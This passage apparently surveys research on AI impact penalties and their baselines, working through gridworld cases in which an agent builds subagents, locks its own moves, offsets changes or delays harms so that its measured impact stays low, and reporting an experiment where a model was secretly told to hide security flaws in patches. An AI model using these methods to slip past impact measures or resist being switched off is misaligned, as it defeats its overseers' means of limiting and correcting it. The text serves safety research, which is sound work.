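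Suppose SA is three squares away. If it went straight to the button on request, V would be 0.73 and the penalty 0.30. If it strayed to a distance of twelve, V would drop to 0.28 and the penalty would be 0.15. If it stayed three squares away but wasted five turns before arriving, V would stay at 0.43 and the penalty would be zero.

Because of the delay, SA can use any square within eight moves of the button, which on an open board means more than 140 squares. Without SA, A would be penalized for every step. It moves only horizontally or vertically, so each step takes it one square closer to the button or one square farther away, for a penalty of 0.048 or 0.043 respectively. Armstrong compares this to someone who keeps little cash in their pocket but always carries a bank card. Neither a penalty on having cash nor a penalty on being unable to get any would restrict that person.

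More auxiliary rewards can close this gap if they restrict SA's movement in different directions. For example, a second red button could be in the same row, twelve moves from A on the opposite side. SA would then have to stay within eight squares of one button and twelve of the other. Since the buttons are twenty squares apart, SA can't leave A's starting square, the only one that satisfies both conditions. But this works only because A gave up its ability to move. If A keeps that ability and stands still, its own route to each button preserves V, and SA just has to avoid helping A.

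Armstrong accepted that the conditions multiply as designers add rewards. He expected an intelligent SA to satisfy many of them at once, and it only has to satisfy enough to bring the penalty below what A would incur by working alone. The board with two buttons suggests that whether offsetting succeeds depends less on the number of rewards than on whether A can keep its own abilities while SA works.

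### Offsetting that people want

In 2018 and 2019, Krakovna counted the absence of offsetting as an advantage of the stepwise baseline. By 2020 she had changed her mind. She told AXRP podcast host Daniel Filan (2021) that some offsetting is desirable, and that the stepwise baseline removes that too.

In her main example, which *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* sets out formally, an agent has to go to the store. It must open the front door to leave the house. If the agent then does nothing, the wind blows in and knocks over a vase. The agent can prevent this by closing the door behind it, which takes one extra action.

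Let V again be 1 while the vase is whole, and suppose the wind breaks the vase one step after the door opens. With rollouts, the stepwise baseline penalizes opening the door by 0.9. As with the car that accelerates towards a red light, preventing the harm afterwards doesn't reduce this penalty. If the penalty covers rises in V as well as falls, closing the door adds a penalty of 1. If it covers only falls, closing the door adds no penalty, but it still uses a step for no benefit.

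Under the inaction baseline, the agent never opens the door and the vase stays intact. Leaving the door open incurs a total discounted penalty of 9, while closing it in time incurs none.

Braking at the red light likewise undoes part of the acceleration, and the agent gets credit for this only if the baseline has the car still parked. Filan had come up with a similar case, in which an agent builds a nuclear power plant and ought to clean up the pollution afterwards.

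Krakovna distinguishes effects that are part of the objective from effects the agent caused while pursuing it. The agent should close a door it opened along the way, since nobody asked for an open door, but it should leave a rescued vase intact because the rescue was what someone asked for. The stepwise baseline has to treat the two cases alike, because the last action and the last state don't show what the task was for.

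Krakovna didn't discuss how a subagent changes this. Suppose A sends SA to the store, with a program that makes it close the door. The forecast at SA's creation then includes a closed door and an intact vase, and A incurs no penalty for either. Similarly, if the pedestrian is three steps down the road, A incurs a penalty of 0.729 for setting off itself, even if it intends to brake at the red light, but no penalty for building an SA that will brake. The stepwise baseline with rollouts therefore gives A a reason to build subagents that prevent these harms, but no reason to prevent them itself.

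So an SA that undoes its own changes isn't necessarily an exploit. The repair prevents the harm in the door and red light examples, but only restores the measurement in the heirloom example. The penalty doesn't distinguish these cases under any of the baselines, because V ends up where it started in all of them.

### Stopping a subagent that is already running

The stepwise baseline can penalize A for switching SA off, just as it penalized A for saving a vase one step before SA would have broken it. The penalty is larger when SA would have kept doing damage for a long time.

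Suppose A needs firewood from ten trees. It builds SA at the edge of a wood of 100 trees, and SA fells one tree per step. A has enough firewood after ten trees, but SA has no stopping rule. Let V be the number of trees standing. With rollouts, A incurs a penalty of about 9.0 for building this SA, because the forecast includes the loss of the whole wood.

If A now switches SA off, 90 trees survive that would have been felled. Under the stepwise baseline with rollouts, a penalty on change in either direction is about 10 for this act, more than A incurred for starting the felling. If the penalty covers only losses, switching SA off adds nothing to it but does not reduce the original 9.0. Without rollouts, SA can clear the entire wood without any penalty, and stopping it incurs a penalty of 1 for the tree it would have felled in that step.

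Under the inaction baseline, each missing tree adds 1 point to the penalty for every step it is missing. Counted from the decision onward, stopping SA reduces A's penalty by about 100 points. Even after accounting for the factor of ten between the summed and averaged penalties, the two baselines give A opposite incentives.

A could give SA a stopping rule, and the stepwise formula rewards this. Creating an SA that stops by itself after ten trees incurs a penalty of 5.9 instead of 9.0. But a stopping rule only covers what A foresees, and people use off-switches mostly for things they didn't foresee. If A learns at step 5 that the wood belongs to a neighbor, or that SA has misread the map, the stepwise baseline gives A no reason to intervene, and perhaps a reason not to.

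With attainable utility, the result depends on how SA affects A's prospects. If A designed SA to leave those prospects exactly as they were, switching SA off usually leaves them unchanged too, so A can do this without a penalty but gains nothing by it.

### A reward for as long as the task stays done

Krakovna's preferred solution in 2020 was to return to the inaction baseline, which allows all offsetting, and use the task reward to prevent the unwanted kind. For the Vase world, Krakovna proposed rewarding the agent at every step while the vase is intact, instead of once for taking it off the belt. If an intact vase adds 1 point of penalty and 2 points of reward per step, the agent scores higher by keeping it intact.

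Krakovna also told Filan that in the first version of the Vase world, the agent collected the one-time reward repeatedly by taking the vase off the belt, putting it back and taking it off again. The experimenters stopped this by arranging the belt so that a returned vase would always stay ahead of the agent. She called the fix a hack and had become less enthusiastic about the test. She thought the task reward should specify what to do, including keeping a rescued vase intact, while the impact penalty should specify what not to do.

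Against a subagent, this remedy helps only by removing A's reason to have SA undo the task after A has collected the reward. It doesn't protect the heirloom. A's task was to fetch the ring, so a reward that continues for as long as A has the ring doesn't depend on what happens to vases, and the penalty for breaking and replacing one is still 1.39.

Lindner and colleagues raised three objections to the proposal, and a subagent strengthens at least two of them. First, a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also make the agent ignore side effects in the states that earn it. A would then have little reason to care how much SA wrecked on the way there. Second, a continuing reward gives the agent a new incentive to prevent its own shutdown. A has no use for SA after earning a one-time reward, but it can use SA as a guard if the reward continues. If the rescued vase brings in a net 1 point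 per step and losing it at step 20 would lose A 1.2 points, a guard is worth building if it loses A less than that. The inaction baseline would still penalize whatever the guard disturbed, which rules out a violent guard more reliably than a discreet one.

Their remaining objection is that many tasks have no finished state to reward. They earn a little at a time, like SA's firewood.

Filan had a different worry, about tasks whose value lies in what people do afterwards. If an agent finds a cure for cancer, patients live longer and do things they wouldn't otherwise have done, all of which depart from the inaction world. A designer can easily reward the agent for as long as the cure exists, but could hardly list everything the patients might do. An SA that kept the cure in a locked cupboard would then preserve the whole reward and remove most of the penalty. Turner had earlier imagined a worse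 version, in which an agent cures cancer and kills an equal number of people to keep its overall impact low. Krakovna agreed that specifying all the good consequences is difficult and thought it might take some information about human preferences, a need that impact penalties were supposed to reduce.

### Restarting the baseline at each reward

For designers who can't write a continuing reward, Krakovna suggested a compromise between the inaction and stepwise baselines. The imagined run of noops begins at the starting state, but restarts from the current state whenever the agent receives a task reward. Once the agent has been rewarded for rescuing the vase, the baseline includes the rescued vase, so the agent has nothing to offset. Before the reward, the agent still gets credit for closing doors and braking at red lights.

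The suggestion works only if rewards are rare. If designers add small rewards for progress, as they often do to speed up learning, the baseline restarts with each reward, and if every step gives a reward, it becomes the stepwise baseline.

A subagent can use the restart to benefit its builder. Suppose SA breaks the vase at step 3 and delivers the ring at step 5 without replacing the vase. A receives its reward, and the baseline restarts from a room with a broken vase. The penalty therefore stops after steps 3 and 4, at a discounted total of 1.39, the same as if SA had bought a new vase. SA is also part of the new baseline, so if A does nothing from then on, it incurs no penalty for SA's later work.

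Krakovna saw that the restart could let delayed effects escape the penalty, and said that the baseline would still need inaction rollouts at each restart and at the end of the episode. With these rollouts, the agent is penalized, before the old baseline disappears, for the difference between the future it has set in motion and the future that would have followed from the old baseline.

How well the settlement works depends on whether it averages or sums the penalties over future steps. If it averages them, as Krakovna and colleagues do in their rollout formula, the broken vase adds a penalty of 1 at step 5, or 0.59 after discounting, and A's total is 1.98. If it sums them, the vase adds 5.90 and A's total returns to 7.29, the full inaction penalty. Summing would therefore close the gap for damage that SA has done by the time of the reward, and for later damage that the forecast includes.

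The incentive to recall SA still disappears at the restart. If the first delivery of firewood counts as a reward, A incurs the penalty for the predicted loss of the wood at that point, and the felling is the default afterwards. As under the stepwise baseline, A has then already been penalized for the machine and has no reason to stop it.

Krakovna described restarting the baseline when the task is complete as "partially stepwise" and said that it all felt a bit hacky. But she wasn't satisfied with leaving the inaction baseline alone either, because the longer an agent works, the more the world in which it never acted differs from the real one, and the less relevant the comparison becomes. She thought it possible that no elegant baseline exists and that designers will have to pick one that isn't too bad in practice.

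### Recent changes and old ones

Naiff and Goel consider an agent that chooses a plan for the next τ steps and compares it with τ steps of noops. Inside that window the comparison works like an inaction baseline, so the agent has a reason to close the door on its way to the shops. They think that incentive is desirable, and that even unwanted offsetting may do little harm if it happens soon after the original change. Reversing something the agent did long ago is more dangerous, because other people may have made decisions that depend on it. If SA built a footbridge for its deliveries ten years ago and children now cross it on their way to school, an inaction baseline still rewards SA for taking it down, but a comparison over a short window doesn't.

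SA can also avoid the penalty by waiting until the window has passed. With τ = 10, a vase that breaks at step 3 and stays broken incurs a total penalty of 4.15 over the window. Replacing it at step 5 reduces this to 1.39, so A has a reason to arrange the repair. If SA waits until step 11 to break the vase, A incurs no penalty. When the next window opens, SA is already running in both of the futures that A compares. Under the full inaction baseline, the same delay would still leave a penalty of 3.14. Naiff and Goel acknowledge that the agent can escape a penalty for effects that arrive after the window. For an agent that can build a machine that waits, this weakness probably matters more than the protection of old footbridges.

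Lindner and colleagues proposed sorting changes by cause instead. Given a causal graph, a task's consequences are whatever follows from its goal state. A good baseline would discourage the agent from interfering with those and leave it free to reverse everything else. The agent could close the door, because the open door led to the shopping trip and didn't follow from it. A could also switch SA off, for the same reason. Their proposal didn't cover tasks without a distinct goal state, and in 2021 they still called offsetting an unsolved problem.

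Even with a perfect graph, A could exploit the order of events by programming SA to fetch the ring first and begin clearing the wood only when the ring arrives. The felling would then follow from the goal state, so the rule that protects a rescued vase from the agent would also protect the felling.

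## Is the baseline at fault, or the way deviation is measured?

Armstrong at first mostly blamed the deviation measure. For each of three penalties, he asked whether A could build a subagent and whether it would gain by doing so. Under twenty billion questions, A could build one but had no reason to. Under attainable utility it had a reason, and under relative reachability the answer depended on the baseline. Krakovna replied that this comparison did not separate the choice of baseline from the choice of deviation measure. She wondered whether the stepwise baseline was the whole cause, and added subagents to her list of its faults, which already included the example of the car on the winding road.

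Her suspicion led to the predictions that twenty billion questions would fail with a stepwise baseline and that attainable utility would hold with an inaction baseline. The first is correct, but the second is mostly wrong, because SA can walk past the red button without changing what A could attain.

### Which combinations hold

Armstrong's later summary, in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, separates the two choices. It assumes that SA already exists and gives the effect on the penalty:

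| Deviation measure | Stepwise inaction baseline | Inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Non-indexical | Neutralized | Holds |
| Indexical, penalty on lost ability | Neutralized | Holds |
| Indexical, penalty on gained ability | Neutralized | Mostly neutralized |

Whether a subagent exploit succeeds depends on how deviation is measured with the inaction baseline, but not with the stepwise baseline, because there A's penalty is zero whenever A does nothing.

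The stepwise column describes that baseline without rollouts. With rollouts, it works almost like an inaction baseline once SA exists, so the right-hand column mostly applies and the deviation measure matters again.

Armstrong also asked whether A could build SA in the first place under each of the three named penalties. His answer was yes for twenty billion questions and relative reachability, and "probably" for attainable utility. The "probably" rests on a few boards where a construction works and on the absence of any proof that it can't work elsewhere. Armstrong thought a superintelligent agent would likely find a way. Designers can reasonably worry about that, but this result has weaker support than the rest of the table.

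Relative reachability does better than attainable utility here only because of what it usually penalizes. One reader suggested using this by choosing auxiliary rewards that are each given for being in one particular state, which would make attainable utility resemble relative reachability. Armstrong answered that both measures already have the same problem with excess power. Excess power defeats the purpose of attainable utility, which is meant to keep A's abilities from growing, but not that of relative reachability, which is meant to keep them high. Turner was less confident about relative reachability, and thought a superintelligent agent could probably get around either penalty with a device that held the measured prospects constant.

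### An agent that blocks its own moves

If the baseline were the only problem, an agent with no subagent would gain little by manipulating an indexical measure. Armstrong tested this on a board with a single robot, A. A starts eight moves from a blue button and seven from a red one, and the direct path to the blue button passes three squares north of the red one. A gets a reward of r the first time it reaches the blue button, and the only auxiliary reward is p, for the first time it reaches the red one. With the stepwise baseline, a move that takes A from n squares away from the red button to m squares away incurs a penalty of p|γⁿ − γᵐ|.

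A can take the direct path or a 46-move detour far from the red button. Armstrong then added a third option, in which A can, without using a turn, make itself unable to move south for the next n turns, where n is more than 30. Its quickest way to the red button is now to walk to the square north of it, wait for the block to end and go south three times, which takes n + 3 turns. A incurs one penalty for this loss of ability, but can then walk straight to the blue button without further penalty, because the wait for the block to end is the same wherever A stands on the path.

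With γ = 0.9, r = 2, p = 1 and a block of 31 turns, the payoffs are:

| Plan | Task reward | Total penalty | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct path | 2γ⁸ = 0.86 | 2(γ³ − γ⁷) = 0.50 | 0.36 |
| Detour | 2γ⁴⁶ = 0.02 | 2(γ⁷ − γ³⁰) = 0.87 | −0.86 |
| Block, then direct path | 2γ⁸ = 0.86 | γ⁷ − γ³⁴ = 0.45 | 0.41 |

A does best by restricting itself, although it never wanted to go south. Armstrong calls this time-inconsistency, meaning that an agent's current preferences differ from those of its future self. Such an agent will give something up to bind its future self, and others can exploit that. People usually bind themselves against temptations they expect, but A rules out a move it would never make, because V measures what A could do and blocking the move changes that.

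These sums discount the task reward but not the penalties. If A discounts both, the direct path is worth 0.54 and the 31-turn block is no longer worthwhile. But a 12-turn block is enough to cover the walk, and it reduces the penalty to γ⁷ − γ¹⁵, or 0.27. The payoff is then 0.59, which beats the direct path whether or not A discounts the penalties.

Armstrong noted that the trick also works with the starting-state and inaction baselines. Nothing on this board moves by itself, so under both baselines A stays seven moves from the red button forever, and the real A incurs a penalty of p|γ⁷ − γⁿ| at every step it spends n moves away. On the direct path these penalties add up to 0.94, again without discounting, and the payoff is −0.08. A would do better to stay where it started, unless it could ensure that it was always at least seven turns from the red button.

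Suppose A fits its southward motor with a lock that takes four turns to open, and A can keep walking while it opens. To reach the red button from the starting square, A needs four moves east, during which the lock opens, and then three moves south. From the square north of the red button, A needs four turns of waiting and three moves south. From the blue button, it needs four moves west and three south. The trip takes seven turns from anywhere on the path, so V never changes. The penalty is therefore zero under all four baselines, and A receives the full payoff of 0.86.

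On this board the restriction does no harm, and A really is slower to reach the red button. A commenter on Armstrong's example pointed out that self-restriction can be desirable if an agent accepts a narrow increase in power instead of a general one. Self-restriction becomes an exploit when it covers only what the penalty measures. In the teleporter world, A begins three turns from the red button: two moves to the glowing square and one jump. Suppose A installs a two-turn lock on teleporting to the red button alone, then moves onto the glowing square. It is still three turns from the red button, so V stays at 0.73Ω and A incurs no penalty, but it can now teleport immediately to anywhere else in the world.

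*Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* applies the same idea to the button gridworld. If A can stop itself from turning while it walks, it can take the short corridor past the red button without a penalty for gaining ability. That would earn it 0.39, compared with 0.19 for sending SA and 0.05 for the winding corridor. Armstrong concluded that the general problem doesn't require subagents. The penalty depends on A's possible future actions, so A can lower it by ruling some of them out, and a subagent is a particularly flexible way to do this.

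In Armstrong's extreme case, A is boxed up inside a subagent, SA. SA has promised to obey A's orders in circumstances that will never arise, and A never gives any. The penalty still measures only A, so SA can become as powerful as it likes. Armstrong wrote that this SA is, in effect, just A with fewer restrictions.

### Why the available actions matter

Armstrong considered two explanations for the time-inconsistency. One was that the stepwise baseline resets at every step, so that A's later self is judged against a different world. The other was that the measure contains a search over everything A could do. To separate them, Armstrong wrote the penalty as

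f(E, K, sₜ, s′ₜ)

where E is the environment and K is the set of actions available to the agent.

Suppose the measure doesn't depend on K. With the starting-state or inaction baseline, A's behavior has no effect on s′ₜ, so the penalty depends only on the current state and is an ordinary reward function. With the stepwise baseline, s′ₜ follows from the previous state, so the penalty depends on two successive states, as many ordinary reward functions do. An agent that maximizes an ordinary reward function has no reason to restrict its own later choices, so the inconsistency comes from the search over A's actions rather than from resetting the baseline.

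Attainable utility and relative reachability both depend on K, because each measures what A could achieve by its best route. Twenty billion questions doesn't depend on K, because it measures features such as the height of a wall, which A can't change by making itself unable to turn south.

Armstrong attached a caveat to this result. A designer could keep K fixed and describe A's loss of the action "south" as a new state in which moving south has the same effect as doing nothing. The agent then counts as time-consistent, though its behavior is the same. Under this description, it puts its future self in a state where some actions don't work, rather than restricting its future self. A writer for the *Alignment Newsletter* made a similar point. Once the restriction is part of the environment, the penalty is an ordinary reward function that happens to depend on whether A has restricted itself,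 and designers don't want to reward self-restriction.

So a proof that an agent maximizes a fixed reward function doesn't rule out the exploit. Designers would have to check whether the measured quantity changes when A gives up an option, no matter how they describe that option.

The result also leaves the stepwise baseline with a fault of its own. When that baseline is combined with a penalty based on twenty billion questions, A has no reason to block its own moves, but it can still build SA, do nothing and incur no penalty for what SA does to the wall. The baseline and the measure are therefore separate faults, and either is enough to let some subagent through. If only the baseline is replaced, A can still rely on the lock on the red button, and if only the measure is replaced, it can still avoid the penalty by choosing the noop.

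### Turner's diagnosis

Turner located the fault in the measure. Commenting on *Appendix*, Turner wrote that the agent can make the formal measure of its power differ from its actual power, and called this the main open problem in impact measurement. Turner compared it to the easier form of wireheading, in which an agent tampers with its own reward signal instead of doing its task. On this view, the fault lies in a design choice that designers can correct without first solving the harder problem of specifying human values.

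Armstrong suggested something similar in his reply. Attainable utility assumes that A will pursue the auxiliary reward, and he thought the formula arguably fails to express this assumption properly.

Another commenter on *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* thought both explanations missed something. If Alice and Bob's son Carl breaks a vase, people consider Carl's age and much else when deciding who is responsible. An impact penalty has no such rules and no way to distinguish a subagent from a human. The commenter considered removing the comparison with doing nothing, but saw that this would give the agent a reason to stop people from becoming good at whatever the auxiliary rewards describe. The commenter expected that robust penalties would need detailed knowledge of their surroundings. Turner disagreed, called responsibility a red herring, and pointed to experiments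 in which simple measures had worked in complex environments. Those experiments had no subagents, so they don't settle this part of the dispute.

### The task reward as its own auxiliary reward

In 2020 Turner proposed a repair that started from an auxiliary reward for survival, which gives the agent 1 point for every step it remains switched on. Turner thought that combining this with a comparison that looks a week ahead would penalize the familiar catastrophes, since hoarding resources and taking over the world both help an agent survive. But a clever agent could build a machine that watches whether the agent is pursuing survival and, if so, holds it to its original chances of surviving. The agent could then gain any other power without a penalty.

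The agent wants power in order to do its task better, so Turner made the task reward the auxiliary reward. The penalty became

λ·|Q(s, a) − Q(s, ∅)| / Q(s, ∅)

where λ is the weight and Q now refers to the task reward. Suppose the agent builds a subagent that cancels this penalty by holding down the agent's ability to earn the task reward. The agent's total payoff is the task reward minus a penalty, so it can never exceed the most task reward the agent could earn. By holding that maximum down, the subagent also holds down the payoff the agent was trying to increase. Turner asked why an agent would build such a thing.

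Further changes followed. Turner left out reward earned in the current step, so that the agent could collect what was in front of it, and dropped the penalty for losing ability. The final version was

λ·max(0, V(sₐ) − V(s∅)) / (V(s) − Q(s, ∅))

Here sₐ is the state after the agent's action, s∅ is the state after a noop, and V is the most task reward the agent could expect. The denominator measures how much the agent loses by pausing for one step. Turner tried this version in the off-switch gridworld, where the agent disabled its switch only when λ was 0.125 or less. With the basic attainable utility penalty from the earlier gridworld experiments, the agent had disabled the switch at weights up to 1.

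If the agent takes the best step towards its goal and that step earns no immediate reward, the denominator is γ times the numerator, so the penalty is λ/γ whatever the step is. Walking one square towards a button therefore incurs the same penalty as seizing a power station, provided that each is the most efficient thing the agent could do next.

Krakovna objected along these lines. She thought that setting the task reward and the penalty against each other would produce an agent that either did nothing or simply pursued its reward, depending on λ. She credited the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah with this point. She also argued that the new penalty couldn't prevent side effects even in principle. Suppose an AI earns reward for designing viruses in a laboratory, and one escapes and causes a pandemic. The AI incurs no penalty for the pandemic, because it doesn't make the AI better at designing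 viruses. It would be penalized for reading a biology textbook, because that would improve its ability to design them.

Turner replied that the proposal was for superintelligent systems, where seeking power might be the main route to disaster, and compared the aim to a factory owner telling a manager to make plenty of paperclips this month but not to increase the factory's capacity. Shah asked whether the manager may repair a broken machine, buy better steel to reduce defects, or make the staff work longer hours. Until such questions were answered, Shah didn't know what it meant to pursue a goal without becoming better able to pursue it. Turner accepted that the equations didn't work as well as hoped, but still thought there was a natural idea behind them.

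### What the repair takes for granted

Turner changed the auxiliary reward and kept the stepwise baseline. The formula compares an action with a single noop from the current state, so once SA is running, A can still avoid a penalty by doing nothing.

A can build SA while keeping the numerator at zero, even though a subagent that pursues A's task makes A better able to complete it. Armstrong found the method, following an earlier comment by a reader called Ofer. Suppose A can't reach the blue button itself. It needs five turns to build SA, which then needs nine turns to walk to the button. A hardwires SA to wait one turn before setting off if A finishes on turn 5, but to leave at once if A finishes on turn 6. SA reaches the button on turn 15 in both cases. At each step of the assembly, A therefore has the same prospects whether it keeps building or pauses for a turn, so the numerator is zero.

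The trick takes A one turn and exploits only the comparison with a one-step pause. Turner listed it among the unsolved problems and observed that, with the auxiliary reward repaired, the next weak point was exactly how inaction is measured. This is what Krakovna's explanation would predict. Turner doubted that the problem was fatal, since people had declared earlier versions of the penalty doomed and then seen their faults corrected. But Turner also took the problem's survival through all the other improvements as some evidence of a harder problem.

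A fixed baseline would prevent this subagent exploit. SA's progress brings the task reward closer, and A can collect it by waiting, so V rises above its baseline value with every square SA covers. But V rises in the same way when A does the job itself. If A walks nine squares to the blue button, the rises in V above its starting value add up to 1.11 after discounting, compared with a task reward of 0.39. Any penalty weight above 0.35 would therefore stop A from setting out. The repaired measure needs the stepwise baseline so that A can do its task, but the exploit succeeds under that baseline.

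By September 2021, Turner had become less hopeful about impact penalties for a different reason. Turner told Filan on AXRP that even if an AI's owners could control its impact perfectly, competition would press them to allow a little more. Such control also wouldn't deal with a system that learned a goal other than the one its designers specified. Turner still valued the stepwise comparison for allowing for people's reactions to the agent, but conceded that it treats a person correcting the agent the same as wind blowing through an open door. Turner didn't yet know how to separate the two.

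Turner also wasn't sure what makes an action a good stand-in for doing nothing. One suggestion was a default that preserves the agent's ability to pursue whatever goal people give it later. In small worlds without other dangers, the default could even keep as many options open as possible. Filan thought keeping the agent's present level of power might suit the real world better, and Turner found this plausible. Turner expected both defaults to fail in the Sushi world, where the agent would keep an option open by taking the dish off the belt. Neither suggestion addresses subagents, and a default that requires A to stay powerful would give it a reason to keep SA nearby.

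### Impact penalties since 2025

Designers still use attainable utility, and they still mostly compare each action with a default in the current state. Nayebi uses the stepwise inaction baseline by name. The agent doesn't observe the world fully, so the penalty compares its beliefs about the next state with the beliefs it would have held after a noop:

(1/k)·Σ |E∅[uᵢ] − E[uᵢ]|

The sum runs over k auxiliary quantities uᵢ, each between 0 and 1. E∅ is the expected value after a noop, and E is the expected value after the agent's action.

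Although Nayebi presents this as an extension of attainable utility, it avoids part of the fault Armstrong found. Each uᵢ is a property of the state, and none of the examples involves a search over what the agent could do. One is the chance that somebody or something in the environment will switch the agent off within a set number of steps while the agent does nothing. Another is whether the agent's values have stayed the same. An agent couldn't lower such a penalty by fitting a lock to its motor. In Armstrong's table, the design belongs roughly with the non-indexical measures in the stepwise column, where a subagent neutralizes the penalty as soon as its builder does nothing.

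Nayebi's protection against subagents therefore has to come from the rest of the framework. One part is the rule that new agents inherit all five goals. Another is the top-priority goal, which rewards the agent for proposing an action and waiting for a person to approve it. The agent would have to propose creating another agent, and the person could refuse, a safeguard that none of the baselines provides. This still depends on the person recognizing that a request to fit some loose parts together is a request to build an agent.

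Nayebi proves an upper limit on the probability that the agent acts without approval, lies or takes an irreversible step over a fixed number of rounds. The limit allows for errors in what the agent has learned and in how it plans. The paper includes no experiments.

A similar penalty has reached language-model agents. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, replace auxiliary rewards with scores from a panel of overseers, which can be smaller language models. An action's penalty is the total difference between the scores for that action and the scores for a cautious default in the same state. After each decision the system adjusts the weight of the penalty:

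λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(ℓₜ − α)

Here ℓₜ is the harm observed, α is the rate of harm the designers will tolerate, and η sets the size of the adjustment. A harmful choice makes the agent more cautious, and a run of harmless choices gradually makes it less cautious. This is a practical answer to the old problem of choosing the weight beforehand.

Overman and Bayati tested the method on 300 real software problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each problem, with different amounts of effort. Half the time, on average, it had secret instructions to hide a security flaw in the most thorough one. The weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 scored each patch in ten separate calls, and the least thorough patch served as the default. With no penalty, the system chose a flawed patch for 55% of the problems and solved 29%. With oversight set to a target of 5%, it chose flawed patches for 5.0%, as intended, and solved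 14.3%. That is about half as many as it solved with no penalty, and slightly more than the 12.0% it would have solved by always choosing the default.

The experiment had one acting agent and didn't test delegation. Choosing the default makes the two sets of scores identical, so the penalty is zero, as it is for a noop under attainable utility. This suggests that an agent could launch a background process in one step and then avoid further penalty by choosing the default. The overseers might well object to the launch, since they score the proposed action and can consider its likely consequences. But the mathematical guarantee assumes that the default is harmless in every state. That assumption fails once a subagent is doing damage while its builder waits, because making the builder more cautious doesn't stop the subagent.

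The wider literature has changed less. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (November 2026) cites papers from 2017 to 2020 when it describes impact baselines. The main proposals and the first objections appeared in those years.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment has compared the baselines with a subagent present. Armstrong worked through his examples by hand, and the agents in the experiments by Krakovna's and Turner's groups had no way to build a subagent. In 2020 Krakovna understood that Armstrong was turning his subagent examples into working gridworlds, and Turner suggested that coding one would be a good project for a newcomer to the field. Krakovna also wanted a test of power-seeking without subagents, in which an agent could put a strawberry on a plate, do so while taking over the world, or do nothing. Under a good penalty, the agent should just put the strawberry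 on the plate over some range of penalty weights, instead of switching directly from taking over the world to doing nothing.

The stepwise column of Armstrong's table follows from simple subtraction and hardly needs testing. Data would help more with the claim qualified by "probably", because nobody knows how often a learning agent would discover a sequence of steps that builds SA with little penalty, or how quickly that becomes harder as designers add auxiliary rewards.

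Turner's later work makes the question more pressing. He told Filan on AXRP that in fairly large environments, a single auxiliary reward generated without any information about the designers' wishes had been enough for good performance. That makes the penalty easy to use for an agent working alone, but if the agent has a subagent, SA has only one quantity to hold steady.
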